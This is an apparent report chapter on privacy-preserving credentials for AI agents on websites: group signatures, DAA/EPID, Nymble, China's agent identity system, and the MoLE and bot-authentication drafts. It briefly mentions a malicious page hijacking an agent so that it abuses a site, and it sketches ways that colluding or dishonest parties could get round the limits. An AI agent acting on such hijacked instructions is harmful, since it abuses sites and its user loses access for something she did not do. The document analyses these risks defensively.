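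However, the same operation makes outright sales safer, because the buyer can lock out the seller. Schlesinger and Katz included it for secure transfers between people. A lender can also avoid being locked out by keeping the credential and answering sites' challenges for the borrower. From the credential alone, the hotel can't tell such a lender from a shopping agent acting for its user. MoLE and Porcelli's scheme both allow people to delegate to software, so neither can forbid lending without also shutting out agents.

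The lender still takes a risk, because her credential loses its value if the borrower abuses the hotel. The traveller's credential also loses its value if a malicious page hijacks her agent and makes it abuse the hotel. With a shared Moderator, she could lose access at all thirty hotels for something she didn't do, and the hotel couldn't later find her credential to restore it. She would need another endorsement or a fallback such as a CAPTCHA.

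### Finding a careless attester

To reduce E, the hotel has to stop accepting attesters that vouch for abusers. Mozilla proposes computing its abuse scores for attesters with Prio, which adds up data without letting any single server read it.

Suppose the hotel accepts three attesters and the second one vouched for the agent. The agent represents this as the list (0, 1, 0) and splits it into two random-looking lists, (37, 82, 5) and (63, 19, 95). Adding the two lists and keeping only the last two digits of each sum gives (0, 1, 0) again. One server receives the first list and another receives the second. Neither list reveals anything alone. Each server adds up the lists from many visits, and the two combine only their totals. A real system would use much larger numbers.

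Doing this once for all new visitors and once for those whose credentials the hotel withdrew might give the following result:

| Attester | New visitors | Withdrawn for abuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| Second | 3,900 | 39 | 1% |
| Third | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The hotel would remove the third attester from its list without learning who had vouched for any particular visitor. This holds only if the two servers don't pool their individual lists. The totals must also cover enough visitors, since a total for one visitor would reveal that visitor's attester. New attesters are harder to judge because they have vouched for few visitors. One abuser among ten visitors gives a rate of 10%, which may be bad luck.

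An abuser also has a reason to lie, because submitting (1, 0, 0) could shift the blame onto an honest attester. A working system would therefore need a proof that the list matches the hidden endorsement. Mozilla's article doesn't explain how to provide one, and the July 2026 MoLE architecture draft has only a one-sentence reminder to discuss the use of Prio. Neither document settles who would run the servers or what every site should count as abuse.

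Removing an attester stops new abusers from using its endorsements, but it doesn't cancel the credentials that earlier visitors obtained with them. The hotel can't tell those credentials from any others, so it has to either wait for their balances to run out or change its own key and make every visitor start again.

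## Group signatures and anonymity that can be lifted

Suppose someone's agent books a hotel suite with a stolen card, and the card's owner complains three weeks later. Refusing the fraudster a new credential won't repay the hotel. To recover its money, the hotel needs the strong accountability of a group signature. Any member of a group can sign a request, and the hotel can check that some member signed it but not which one. An appointed party, called the opener, holds a secret key that reveals the signer.

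*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that harms such as fraud and breach of contract require a reliable way to trace an agent's action to a specific person or company, available only through due legal process. It argues that monitoring an agent does not identify a defendant, a damaged reputation does not repay the victim, and preventive limits always miss something. The paper concedes that the person identified may not be the one responsible, since a fraudster can pay someone else to register. It does not consider a cash deposit or an insurance fund, either of which could repay the victim without revealing anyone's name. A deposit covers losses only up to its own size, so the case for naming the culprit is strongest for large frauds.

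### Joining, signing, opening and removal

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004), in *Short Group Signatures*, got them down to under 200 bytes, short enough for cars to sign the safety messages they broadcast to one another. Suppose that the group has three members, the vendors Ash, Birch and Cedar, and that all results are again remainders after division by 23. The scheme has five operations:

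1. **Join.** An issuer with the secret key 4 gives each vendor a pair of numbers. Birch gets 13 and 5. The pair is valid because 13 to the power 5 + 4 leaves 3, which is the group's public number. At realistic sizes, only someone who knows the issuer's key can make new pairs.
2. **Sign.** Birch encrypts its 13 so that only the opener can read it. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted number belongs to a valid pair, and a hash ties the proof to this particular request.
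3. **Verify.** The hotel checks the proof with the group's public key, which is the same whoever signed. A pairing lets it check the relation between the numbers without seeing the 13, the 5 or the issuer's 4.
4. **Open.** The opener decrypts the 13 and looks it up in the list of members.
5. **Revoke.** The group publishes the expelled member's pair and changes its public number. The other members adjust their pairs to match.

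The public key contains 16, 6 and 2, and the opener keeps two secret powers, 3 and 5, chosen so that 16³ and 6⁵ both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. To encrypt 13, Birch picks two random numbers, 2 and 4, and sends the remainders of 16², 6⁴ and 13 × 2²⁺⁴, which are 3, 8 and 4. The opener computes 3³ × 8⁵, which leaves 18, and divides 4 by 18 to get 13, because 18 × 13 leaves 4. If Birch picks 1 and 1 for its next request, it sends 16, 6 and 6 instead. With numbers of realistic size, the hotel can't tell that both messages contain the same 13.

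Suppose the group expels Birch. It publishes Birch's pair, (13, 5), and 13 replaces 3 as the public number. Ash, whose pair is (9, 2), computes (13 ÷ 9) to the power 1 ÷ (2 − 5), which is 8 in this arithmetic. Its new pair, (8, 2), is valid because 8 to the power 2 + 4 leaves a remainder of 13. Birch can't update its pair this way because it would have to divide by 5 − 5, which is zero.

| Vendor | Pair before | Pair after Birch's expulsion |
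|---|---|---|
| Ash | 9 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Birch | 13 and 5 | None |
| Cedar | 18 and 1 | 3 and 1 |

Anyone can read the published pair and sign as Birch at a site that still uses the old public number. Boneh and colleagues therefore require every verifier to receive the update at the same time, which would be difficult across thousands of hotels. *Foundations of Fully Dynamic Group Signatures* (Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues, 2016) lists other methods. A signer can prove that it isn't on a list of expelled members, or that it belongs to the current membership, which the manager condenses into one short value. The manager can also send the list of expelled members only to the sites, which then test each signature against it. This spares honest members any work, but designers have to relax some security requirements to allow the test.

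The signature takes 192 bytes whatever the size of the group, whereas a simple OR proof adds about 64 bytes for each attester. That figure dates from 2004 and is for a signature as secure as a 1,024-bit RSA key. Privacy Pass uses keys twice that length, so a present-day version of the signature would be longer. The hotel also has less control than with issuer hiding, which lets it choose which organisations to accept. In a group signature, the issuer decides who belongs to the group, and the hotel has to accept the whole group or none of it.

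### What anonymity and traceability mean exactly

*Foundations of Group Signatures*, by Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, replaced a long list of informal requirements with two definitions, each stated as a game against an attacker.

In the game for full anonymity, the attacker receives the secret keys of every member, and can ask the opener to open any signatures it likes. It then picks a message and two members, say Ash and Birch. One of them, chosen at random, signs the message, and the attacker has to say which. It may go on requesting openings of every signature except this one. Its advantage is

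Pr(it answers "Birch" when Birch signed) − Pr(it answers "Birch" when Ash signed).

Pure guessing gives an advantage of zero. The scheme is fully anonymous if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has only a negligible advantage. Negligible means that as the key length k grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on for every power of k.

In the definition of full traceability, the attacker has the opener's key and the secret keys of any members it chooses to corrupt, and it can ask honest members to sign messages. It wins if it produces a valid signature that the opener can't trace to anyone, or that the opener traces to an honest member who never signed that message. If no realistic attacker wins with more than negligible probability, Ash and Cedar can't pool their keys to frame Birch, even after stealing the opener's key. But the opener can trace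 a signature only to a member's key, so if a thief signs with a copy of Birch's key, the opener will name Birch.

Boneh and colleagues proved a weaker kind of anonymity, against an attacker who never sees a signature opened. They considered this reasonable because whoever deploys the scheme will probably control openings carefully. But a hotel that files complaints and hears the results sees openings, so a system for websites should use a scheme that meets the stronger definition.

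The definitions by Bellare and colleagues assume a fixed group and one fully trusted manager who creates all the keys. Vendors would join and leave, however, and would not want a manager who could sign in their names. To prevent such forgery, Boneh and colleagues sketch a scheme in which each member adds its own secret when it joins. Bootle and colleagues separate the manager who admits members from the one who traces signatures, and require the tracer to supply a publicly verifiable proof that it has named the right signer. They also found that some schemes let new members backdate signatures. A vendor that joined in June could produce a signature that appeared to come from March, and an honest older member might be suspected if nobody traced it.

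A group signature's anonymity may also be temporary. The signature must contain the signer's encrypted identity for the opener to recover, so anyone who breaks the encryption can recover it too. A hotel that stored these signatures and later gained access to a large quantum computer could open them all. Blind RSA tokens don't have this weakness.

### Vendors or users as members

When the group's members are vendors, the hotel sees only that one of them signed the fraudster's booking. After the card's owner complains, the hotel sends the opener the signed request and the bank's notice of the disputed payment. The opener names Birch as the signer and proves that it has opened the signature correctly. Birch then searches its logs for the customer whose agent sent the request. The hotel now has a company to complain to or sue, but it learns the customer's name only if Birch kept adequate logs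 and discloses the name.

This arrangement suits agents that run on the vendor's own servers, because the signing key can stay there. If Birch's agents ran on customers' computers, each would need a copy of the key, and any customer who extracted it could sign as Birch anywhere. The agents could instead ask Birch to sign each request, but then Birch would learn of every site they visited. Expelling a vendor because of one fraudster also shuts out all of that vendor's agents, which would be more than 8,000 if the 50,000 agents are spread evenly over the six vendors.

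If each user or agent is a member, the group can expel the fraudster without expelling anyone else. The vendors then have to share a group, because if each had its own, the group's key would identify the vendor, as with one-time tokens. The opener can also identify individuals, and whoever admits members keeps a register of tens of thousands of people. The register could hold only a vendor's name and an account number for each person, in which case Birch would still have to supply the customer's identity. Upkeep is harder too, because with the method of Boneh and colleagues, all the remaining members must update their keys after every expulsion.

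Neither arrangement limits how often anyone visits. A member can sign any number of requests, and the hotel can't tell they came from the same source, so the hotel would still need something like ARC's hidden counter.

### Who may open a signature

The opening procedure of Boneh and colleagues checks that the signature is valid and then decrypts it, without requiring evidence of fraud. If a hotel merely wants to know whose agent is visiting and the opener is willing to help, the cryptography doesn't prevent this. The proof that Bootle and colleagues require prevents false accusations, but it doesn't reveal unnecessary openings. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues treats it as a central danger that a manager could improperly lift someone's anonymity without the person ever finding out.

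An industry body could act as opener. It would understand the technology and could answer within days, but its judgement might depend on who paid for it, since vendors would have reasons to keep their names out of disputes and hotels would want a name for every unpaid bill. A court is more independent and can weigh evidence, but few hotels would go to court over a two-night booking, especially if the vendor were in another country.

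Several parties could also hold the key jointly, so that none can open a signature alone. The opener's secret powers, 3 and 5, could be split so that a hotel association holds 1 and 4 and a consumer group holds 2 and 1. Given Birch's signature, the association computes 3¹ × 8⁴, which leaves 6, and the consumer group computes 3² × 8¹, which leaves 3. Multiplying these results gives the same 18 that the single opener found, and dividing 4 by 18 again gives 13.

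He and colleagues accept that this kind of joint control resists abuse better than any institutional promise. But the holders have to protect and replace their shares of the key, and a legitimate complaint stalls if one of them is unavailable. If a government appoints all the holders, they are only as independent as the government lets them be. Cryptographers have also designed schemes in which the opener needs a second key that works for only one particular message, and a separate authority decides whether to release that key.

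Even a careless opener would be too slow to help a hotel alter the page during the visit in question, but its openings could help the hotel identify agents on later visits. A hotel that obtained a few hundred openings could match the names to the fingerprints and timing it had recorded, and train a classifier to recognise each vendor's agents on arrival. An opener should therefore check the evidence in each case, limit how many signatures it opens for any one site, and publish the totals.

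### Direct Anonymous Attestation and EPID

The closest relatives of group signatures in wide use have no opener. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip for device attestation. A bank receiving an attestation needs to know that the chip is genuine, but it shouldn't be able to recognise the chip elsewhere. For this purpose, the industry consortium behind these chips adopted Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which is in effect a group signature that nobody can open. A computer and a site can also agree on a pseudonym, which lets that site recognise repeat visits without helping other sites do so. Manufacturers have built DAA into millions of chips, and the current specification, TPM 2.0, supports an elliptic-curve version.

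DAA has no opener, so it needs another way to exclude a compromised chip. Suppose a chip's secret number is 5. With each signature, the chip picks a random number, raises it to the fifth power, and divides the result by 23. It sends the random number and the remainder. If the random number is 4, it sends 4 and 12, because 4⁵ leaves a remainder of 12. If a hacker extracts the 5 and publishes it, sites can repeat the calculation on the first number in each signature and refuse the signature if the result matches the second. Sites can use the same test to link any of the chip's old signatures they have kept. But if the hacker keeps the 5 private, nobody can exclude the chip without giving up full unlinkability.

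Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which Intel developed, closes this gap. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, explain that a revocation manager can exclude a device using a signature it has made, without knowing its key. The manager puts the signature's pair, 4 and 12, on a list. Every device then has to prove, in zero knowledge, that raising 4 to its own secret power does not leave 12. A chip whose secret is 3 can prove this because 4³ leaves 18, but the chip whose secret is 5 can't because 4⁵ leaves 12.

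This would let the hotel submit the signature from the fraudulent booking even three weeks later. The fraudster's agent would then fail its next check, although nobody would learn whose agent it was. But every honest agent would have to prove on each visit that it made none of the listed signatures. Each listed signature requires about three exponentiations by the signer and two by the site, so a list of 1,000 adds about 3,000 for the signer and 2,000 for the site to each visit. Someone must also decide which signatures go on the list.

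Intel's 2016 white paper *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* reported that more than 2.5 billion EPID credentials had been issued since 2008. The figure doesn't measure how often they were used, but it shows that a manufacturer can equip very large numbers of devices with anonymous signatures.

On 2 April 2025, Intel closed the service that used EPID to check SGX, a protected area inside its processors. It directed customers to alternatives that include attestation with ECDSA, an ordinary signature scheme that doesn't hide the signer in a group. Intel had already dropped EPID from its newer server processors. It said data-centre customers preferred ECDSA because it gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure, and it didn't mention any weakness in EPID's cryptography. Those customers were mostly checking machines they operated or rented,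 so they needed anonymity less than a traveller does, but hotels might also prefer a system they can run themselves.

### Blocking offenders without naming them

Nymble uses two separate managers to let sites block anonymous users who misbehave. The first sees a user's network address and issues a pseudonym for it. The second sees only the pseudonym and issues a series of tickets for a particular site. The user shows the site a different ticket in each time period. If the user misbehaves, the site sends the ticket to the second manager and receives a value that lets it recognise that user's remaining tickets for the day. The site still cannot link the user's earlier visits. The user has to trust the managers not to combine their records, because together they could work out who had visited which site.

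Porcelli describes a later design, SyRA, that turns an existing identity into one pseudonym for each site or other context. A hotel could block the pseudonym it sees, and a bank would see a different one. Porcelli notes that Nymble and SyRA both assume a credential already exists and don't explain where a website would get it, so a hotel would still have to decide which attesters to accept.

zk-promises, a research design from 2024, removes the need for a manager who can link visits. Each time the user acts, they leave the site a one-time "callback", through which it can later send a penalty. The user keeps their own record of standing, such as a reputation score. Before acting again, they must prove in zero knowledge that they have applied every penalty sent to them up to a recent moment. The hotel could thus punish the booking after three weeks, as with EPID, but it could also lower the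 fraudster's score instead of imposing a complete ban. It has to trust the proof system, and all the parties need to see the same up-to-date list of penalties. The user doesn't have to trust anyone to keep their identity secret, but depends on the site to penalise fairly.

### China's split-knowledge binding

He and colleagues describe a national identity system for AI agents in China that aims to hide owners' names from businesses while letting the state obtain them. Under what they call split-knowledge binding, two government bodies each hold half of the link between an agent and its owner. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the owner is, and the State Information Center knows which agents the owner has.

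An owner registers once and can then add agents:

1. The State Information Center's app sends the owner to the ministry's identity service, which checks their face and identity. The service returns a reference number that stands for this person, and no name. Any other organisation would receive a different number for the same person.
2. The State Information Center links the reference to the public key of the owner's agent, and issues a credential that contains neither the name nor the reference.
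3. When a website requires accountability, the agent uses the credential to prove that a verified person or company stands behind it. The website keeps the proof.

To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the State Information Center to hand over the reference, then compels the ministry to turn the reference into a name. Only the legal authority sees both the agent and the name. A hacker or a corrupt official at one of the two bodies would get either agents or names, but could not match them.

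The separation between the two bodies is institutional, so no key prevents an improper trace, and a state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The design assumes that the two bodies don't combine their records outside the legal process, that the ministry passes on no identifying details, and that nobody has tampered with the owner's device. The system doesn't notify people when an authority traces them. Each body can log its own step, but no auditor can currently join the two logs to check a whole trace, because joining them would reveal who owned the agent.

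The system also lets hotels link an agent's visits and combine their records of it, because its public identifier stays the same at every site. If one hotel worked out from an agent's behaviour that Birch had made it, it could share that fact along with the identifier, and every later hotel would know the vendor on arrival. Tracing can also fail. One face check lets a person register any number of agents, so a fraudster needs to bribe only one stand-in. Tracing also can't show whether an action came from an agent or from a sub-agent that shares its key.

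No independent evaluation supports the design yet. He and his colleagues say that its mechanisms work in internal testing, but their paper reports no measurements and appeared before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026. They promise to publish later how often authorities use the tracing power, as far as government rules on data allow. He heads a company that helped build the platform and owns part of the venture that runs it, and several co-authors work for the institutions that operate it. The paper discloses these interests and discusses the system's weaknesses at length.

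China's system uses ordinary credentials and separate records rather than group signatures. Web Bot Auth and the MoLE drafts don't use them either. It is unclear whether anyone has deployed group signatures for AI agents. A deployment would be unusual, since *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* found in 2025 that anonymous credentials, the broader family, were still not widely used after about 25 years of research.

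## The proposed standards for anonymous web agents

Three proposals would bring anonymous credentials to ordinary websites. Mozilla's PACT covers web visitors in general, and the MoLE drafts turn it into technical specifications. Anonymous Bot Authentication, by Rescorla and Barnes, adapts MoLE to automated visitors and comes closest to what the traveller's agent needs.

### The April and July versions

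Rescorla and Barnes's first version of Anonymous Bot Authentication, from April 2026, combined Privacy Pass with ARC. The agent proved once, in zero knowledge, that an attester had approved it, and the site then issued an ARC credential for the agent's later requests. This way, the agent didn't have to make a slow, large proof for every page.

Rescorla and Barnes rejected other credentials for the first stage. An agent can show a Camenisch–Lysyanskaya credential, an older design, to the same site any number of times, so the site couldn't limit how often the agent used it. BBS credentials need pairings and have no obvious successor that resists quantum computers.

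The July version keeps both stages but takes them from MoLE. Longfellow still handles the first, and ACT replaces ARC in the second. With ACT, the hotel can cut off an abuser early, but the agent can make only one request at a time. This limit hardly affects an agent looking for one room, but a crawler that fetches hundreds of pages at once would have to slow down or hold many credentials. The July version also lets a separate company act as Moderator, whereas with ARC the site had to issue and check its own credentials.

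In Budget Privacy Pass, one of MoLE's alternatives to ACT, Schlesinger and colleagues build a balance out of ordinary tokens worth 1, 2, 4, 8 credits and so on, like coins. An agent with 10 credits might hold an 8 and a 2. To pay a charge of 3, it could hand over the 8 and get back a 4 and a 1. The hotel would learn that the agent had at least 8 credits, whereas ACT would reveal only that it had at least 3. Schlesinger and colleagues recommend this method for services that already issue Privacy Pass tokens and need only rough balances.

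### One visit to the hotel

Suppose that Birch, the vendor of the traveller's agent, uses a registry that vouches for companies' agents, and that the hotel is its own Moderator. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *MoLE HTTP Transport*, specify how the messages travel inside ordinary web requests. The visit has six steps:

1. **Registration.** Birch asks the registry to endorse the agent. The registry checks, for example, that Birch is a registered corporation and controls a web domain or a block of network addresses. It then signs an endorsement, a small file that the agent keeps. The registry learns who Birch is, but not which sites the agent will visit.
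2. **Challenge.** The agent asks the hotel for its list of rooms. The hotel replies that the agent needs a credential. At this point it knows only what any web request reveals, such as the network address and the traveller's dates.
3. **Proof.** The agent proves that it holds a valid endorsement and asks for a credential. The hotel learns that the registry endorsed this visitor and that nobody has used the same endorsement at the hotel in the current period. It doesn't learn that the visitor is Birch's. The registry takes no part in this step and learns nothing from it.
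4. **Issue.** The hotel returns a credential with a starting balance, which is the same for every agent that the registry endorses.
5. **Presentation.** The agent repeats its request and presents the credential. The hotel tests whether the balance covers the charge, learns only the answer, and sends the list of rooms.
6. **Update.** Along with the page, the hotel returns a replacement credential. It can change the balance without seeing it, or end the agent's access by returning no replacement.

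If the agent returns next week, it presents its credential immediately, and the hotel can't link the new visit to the first. A valid credential doesn't entitle the agent to a room list. Schlesinger and colleagues expect sites to weigh it alongside other evidence about a visitor.

The hotel can send the page without requiring a credential and attach the challenge as an offer, for example of a higher limit. When a credential is optional, agents should sometimes ignore the offer at random, so that sites keep working for visitors without one. This would help hobbyists whom no attester will endorse, although a site could still make the credential compulsory.

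MoLE's Longfellow protocol appears to produce the same nullifier at every site, which Rescorla and Barnes list as an open issue. They want the agent to compute its nullifier from a secret, the Moderator's web domain and the current period. The agent could then use one endorsement at thirty hotels and show each hotel a different nullifier.

They also don't specify how the agent gets its secret. If the registry knew the secret, it could compute the nullifier for any hotel and period, and the registry and hotel could then identify the agent by comparing records. To prevent this, the agent would have to create the secret itself and get the registry to sign the endorsement without seeing the secret, or use a key that never leaves the agent's own hardware.

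A dishonest Moderator could also misuse the test in step 5 to recognise returning visitors. It could give each new visitor a different starting balance, such as 37 credits for one of them. When a visitor later presents a credential, the Moderator charges one credit at a time until the test fails. If that happens after 37 charges, the Moderator has recognised that visitor. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want agents to limit how many times they answer during one visit.

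### When the attester's name reveals the vendor

In the visit above, the hotel learned which registry had vouched for the agent as its attester. MoLE requires the agent to hide the attester, but Rescorla and Barnes make this optional. If the proof names the attester, the vendor stays hidden only when that attester also vouches for other vendors.

Naming the attester lets the hotel adjust its limits. It could allow 500 searches to agents from a registry that vets companies carefully and 50 to agents from one that requires only a $100 fee. Rescorla and Barnes suggest hiding the attester only among others that make equivalent checks, so that the hotel can apply the same limit to all of them.

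The number of endorsements each vendor gets also matters. If the hotel allows 100 searches a month per endorsement and the registry gives Birch only one, Birch's 8,000 agents have to share those 100 searches and, with ACT, take turns. If every agent has its own endorsement, they can make 800,000 searches a month. But if the registry charged $100 per endorsement, Birch would have to pay $800,000, which might deter an honest vendor as well as an abuser.

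Rescorla and Barnes compare attesters to certificate authorities, because millions of websites rely on a small number of those authorities to vouch for their identities. They would like an agent to need only a few registrations to visit most of the web. The outcome they least want is for site after site to require an endorsement from a different attester.

A site could also act as its own attester. Rescorla and Barnes consider this impractical for small sites, because agents wouldn't register with each one, but workable for a company that serves many sites, such as Cloudflare. Cloudflare would know every registered vendor but couldn't tell from a proof which one was visiting. It could refuse to register a vendor, which would shut that vendor out of every site that relied on Cloudflare. To exclude the vendor from the hotel alone, Cloudflare would need to run a separate Moderator for the hotel.

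### Two ways to equip an agent

The traveller's agent could carry her own credential instead of one obtained through Birch. Her credential doesn't show that software is acting, and the attester that endorsed her wouldn't need to know that an agent will use the endorsement. According to Mozilla, the site wouldn't need to give the agent any more access than it would give her. If the agent breaks the rules, she loses access, but the hotel can't link the agent's visits to her own.

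Sharing a credential has practical drawbacks. Schlesinger and colleagues require software to keep a credential locked to one session for some time after using it. Otherwise, a Moderator could delay a credential in one session, see which other session suddenly could not present one, and conclude that both belonged to the same person. If the traveller opens the hotel's site while her agent is searching it, one of them may have to wait or use another credential. And if the agent runs on Birch's servers, she has to trust Birch with a credential that affects her own access to the web.

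Alternatively, the vendor's own attester or a registry of agents can endorse the agent. This also works for a crawler with no particular user behind it. If these attesters endorse only agents, the hotel can set separate rules for agents without having to detect them from fingerprints. Issuer hiding can still conceal the vendor, but a dishonest hotel would know that the visitor was an agent and could send all agents altered content.

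Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, argues that PACT forces websites to decide separately whether a visitor is a person and whether an agent is allowed in. The credentials alone can't enforce that separation. If hotels treated declared agents worse than people, vendors would have a reason to use their customers' credentials instead, and the hotels couldn't detect this from the credentials.

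Cloudflare's June 2026 announcement described PACT as a way to "prove that a human is in the loop". That is misleading when an agent carries its user's credential, because the user may be asleep while the agent searches, even though she may lose access if it misbehaves.

### What the bot draft lets a site do

Rescorla and Barnes compare their design with a list of uses that other engineers had collected for authenticating bots. They leave some unsupported on purpose, because those uses would make it easy for sites to discriminate against individual bots:

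| Use | Supported? | How it works or why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each agent's requests | Yes | The Moderator sets a limit for each credential |
| Admit only agents that meet a condition, such as belonging to a non-profit | Yes | An attester checks the condition |
| Admit only agents that take part in a scheme, such as paying for access | Yes | An attester confirms that they take part |
| Recognise approved agents that change or share network addresses | Yes | The credential doesn't depend on the address |
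| Tell agents from people | Sometimes | Attesters must endorse one group or the other, and the proof must show which |
| Send all agents a different page | Sometimes | The site must first be able to tell agents from people |
| Send one particular agent a different page | Generally no | The credential doesn't show which agent is visiting |
| Allow or block agents by name | Only in some versions | The site can choose attesters, but not the agents they endorse |
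| Audit what a particular agent has done | No | The site can't link the agent's requests |

The draft's summary describes lists of named agents as unsupported, but its detailed analysis allows some versions. For example, if an attester endorsed only the agents on an approved list, a site could accept only that attester. If each vendor had its own attester, the site could block vendors by name, but the credential would no longer hide an agent's vendor. Rescorla and Barnes warn that more precise controls give agents less privacy and are harder to run at scale.

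The design also makes it hard for anyone to judge an individual agent. The hotel sees how visitors behave but can't build a record of any one agent, so Rescorla and Barnes make the attester responsible for assessing agents and passing the result to sites. The attester knows each agent it endorsed but doesn't see what the agent does at the hotel. The hotel could use Mozilla's proposed abuse scores to decide which attesters to drop, but the attester couldn't use them to identify the agent that caused the trouble.

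Some abuse also becomes harder to notice. A fraudster who tries stolen passwords one after another looks like many unrelated visitors, although the hotel can still compare network addresses. Two operators that visit different sites could pool their endorsements to get twice the normal limit. For example, if one copies only hotel prices and the other only airfares, each can use both endorsements on its own sites.

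### Attackers, collusion and quantum computers

MoLE is meant to protect visitors against stronger attackers than it protects sites against. Schlesinger and colleagues set three privacy goals. Nobody should be able to link the grant of an endorsement to its use, discover which attester granted it, or link two presentations of a credential. These protections should hold even if attesters and Moderators collude, break the protocol's rules and have a powerful quantum computer.

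Each endorsement a site accepts should correspond to exactly one that a trusted attester granted, and each credential it accepts should be one that its Moderator issued and that nobody has already used. These requirements should hold against an attacker who can run many agents, break the rules and control attesters that the site doesn't trust, but who can't obtain endorsements in breach of a trusted attester's rules and has no quantum computer.

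The two standards differ because an attacker can analyse recorded messages years later, whereas a forged endorsement is useless once its period has expired. But attackers with powerful quantum computers could forge endorsements for the current period, so sites would have to move to new cryptography before such computers exist.

The model's guarantees don't cover theft of the hotel's key as Moderator. A thief with that key can create credentials with any balance, though they work only where the hotel is the Moderator. The guarantees also don't cover side channels such as network addresses and timing.

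Sites' protection also depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't yet solve. Schlesinger and colleagues build IHAT on the P-256 curve and use the SHA-256 hash function to tie messages to challenges. Anyone who found a fast way to compute P-256 private keys from public ones could forge endorsements from any attester that uses IHAT, even without a quantum computer. It is unclear whether any cryptanalysis published in 2026 weakens these assumptions, and the July drafts mention none.

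The threat model describes what the protocols should achieve, but nobody has yet shown that they achieve it. In the July protocols draft, the privacy and security sections are little more than lists of topics to cover.

### Backers and progress

PACT began with a problem statement that Dennis Jackson of Mozilla published in December 2025. The statement went to an anti-fraud community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises browser features. In May 2026, engineers met for three days at Cloudflare's London office and combined several technical proposals into one architecture. In a report to the group, Google engineer Schlesinger (2026) wrote that their first priority was to spare people repeated checks by letting one site rely on another site's check. The participants decided that this should also cover AI agents in browsers because these agents, like browsers, act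 for users.

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge had committed to developing PACT and submitting it for standardisation. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, joined them because each extra check can lose a shop a sale. These companies could build PACT into widely used browsers and shops, but Apple, which makes Safari, is not among the partners named in the announcement.

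Some backers also stand to gain. Cloudflare already controls access to many websites, so it would be an obvious Moderator for them. Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom works at Cloudflare, acknowledge that large Moderators have an advantage because they see more of each visitor's behaviour and can limit abuse across more sites. Mozilla responds that each site would choose its own Moderator.

Mozilla planned to take the cryptographic protocols to the IETF and the browser interface to the W3C. On 31 July, Manic reported that PACT was not yet live. The MoLE drafts still leave out much of what a working system would need:

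- Schlesinger and colleagues haven't decided how often attesters and Moderators should change their keys, or in what format they should publish them.
- An agent has no agreed way to check that the attesters on a site's list are real, or to check a site's settings without revealing itself.
- The worked example in the protocols draft has an agent fetch its endorsement only after a site challenges it, although the architecture draft discourages this because the timing could link the two events.
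- Schlesinger and colleagues have yet to settle what happens when a credential is too large for the header of a web response. One possibility is to send a link from which the agent can download it.

No IETF working group had adopted the work as of the July drafts, but the IETF has created a public mailing list for MoLE in its security area. The list covers only the architecture, the protocols and the cryptography they need. The London participants planned an informal side meeting at the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna. The IETF (2026) scheduled five sessions there to consider possible new areas of work. Three dealt with how AI agents find or communicate with one another, but none was about MoLE. The Privacy Pass working group, which is developing ARC, also included an update on the London workshop in the agenda for one of its 2026 meetings, according to slides from the IETF (2026).

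Web Bot Auth is further along because vendors already use it and a working group has adopted it. Rescorla and Barnes submitted their bot draft as individuals, and it is meant to inform readers, not to become a standard. The IETF held its last meeting of 2026 in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, but it is unclear whether MoLE or the bot draft progressed there. Unless newer versions replace them, the July versions of the MoLE drafts expire on 7 January 2027 and the July version of the bot draft expires on 20 January.

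## How large the crowd is and what splits it

In MoLE, the crowd that hides an agent changes partway through a visit. When the traveller's agent first asks the hotel for a credential, Schlesinger and colleagues count everyone with a valid endorsement from an attester on the hotel's list. When the agent later presents the credential, they count only visitors with a credential from the same Moderator under the same policy.

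The crowd can shrink sharply between the two steps. Suppose 50,000 agents hold endorsements that the hotel accepts, but only 40 have exchanged one for the hotel's credential this month. If the hotel is its own Moderator, a returning agent hides among those 40. If thirty such hotels shared a Moderator, the agent could hide among as many as 1,200. Large Moderators therefore offer better privacy as well as better control of abuse, so a few are more likely to dominate.

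These figures count visitors, so they measure how hard it is to single out one agent, not to identify its vendor. If Birch had made all 50,000 agents, the hotel would know the vendor of every one. The crowd conceals an agent's vendor only if it includes agents from several vendors and no vendor made too large a share of them.

### Why counting vendors misleads

Suppose ten vendors' agents present identical proofs, and one vendor accounts for 70% of the visits. A hotel that always guesses that vendor is right 70% of the time. If all ten vendors had equal shares of the visits, it would be right only 10% of the time.

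Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the vendors' shares of the visits are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = p₁ × log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ × log₂(1/p₂) + …

The largest vendor contributes 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7), or 0.36 bits. Each of the others has a share of 1/30, so together they contribute 9 × (1/30) × log₂(30), or 1.47 bits. The total is 1.83 bits, and 2 to the power 1.83 is about 3.6, which is the effective number of vendors. On average, the hotel is as uncertain about an agent's vendor as it would be with 3.6 vendors of equal size.

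Even 3.6 overstates the protection against a single guess. A hotel choosing among 3.6 equally likely vendors would be right 28% of the time. A hotel that is right 70% of the time is in effect choosing among only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4.

Bits also measure how much a clue from outside the credential reveals. A characteristic that one visitor in 1,024 has reveals ten bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Ten bits reduce a crowd of a million visitors to about 977, and it takes about 20 bits to single out one visitor. But in the ten-vendor example, the hotel needs only 1.83 bits on average to be certain of the vendor, so it could know which company made the traveller's agent while she is still hidden among a thousand people.

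### Vendor shares in 2026

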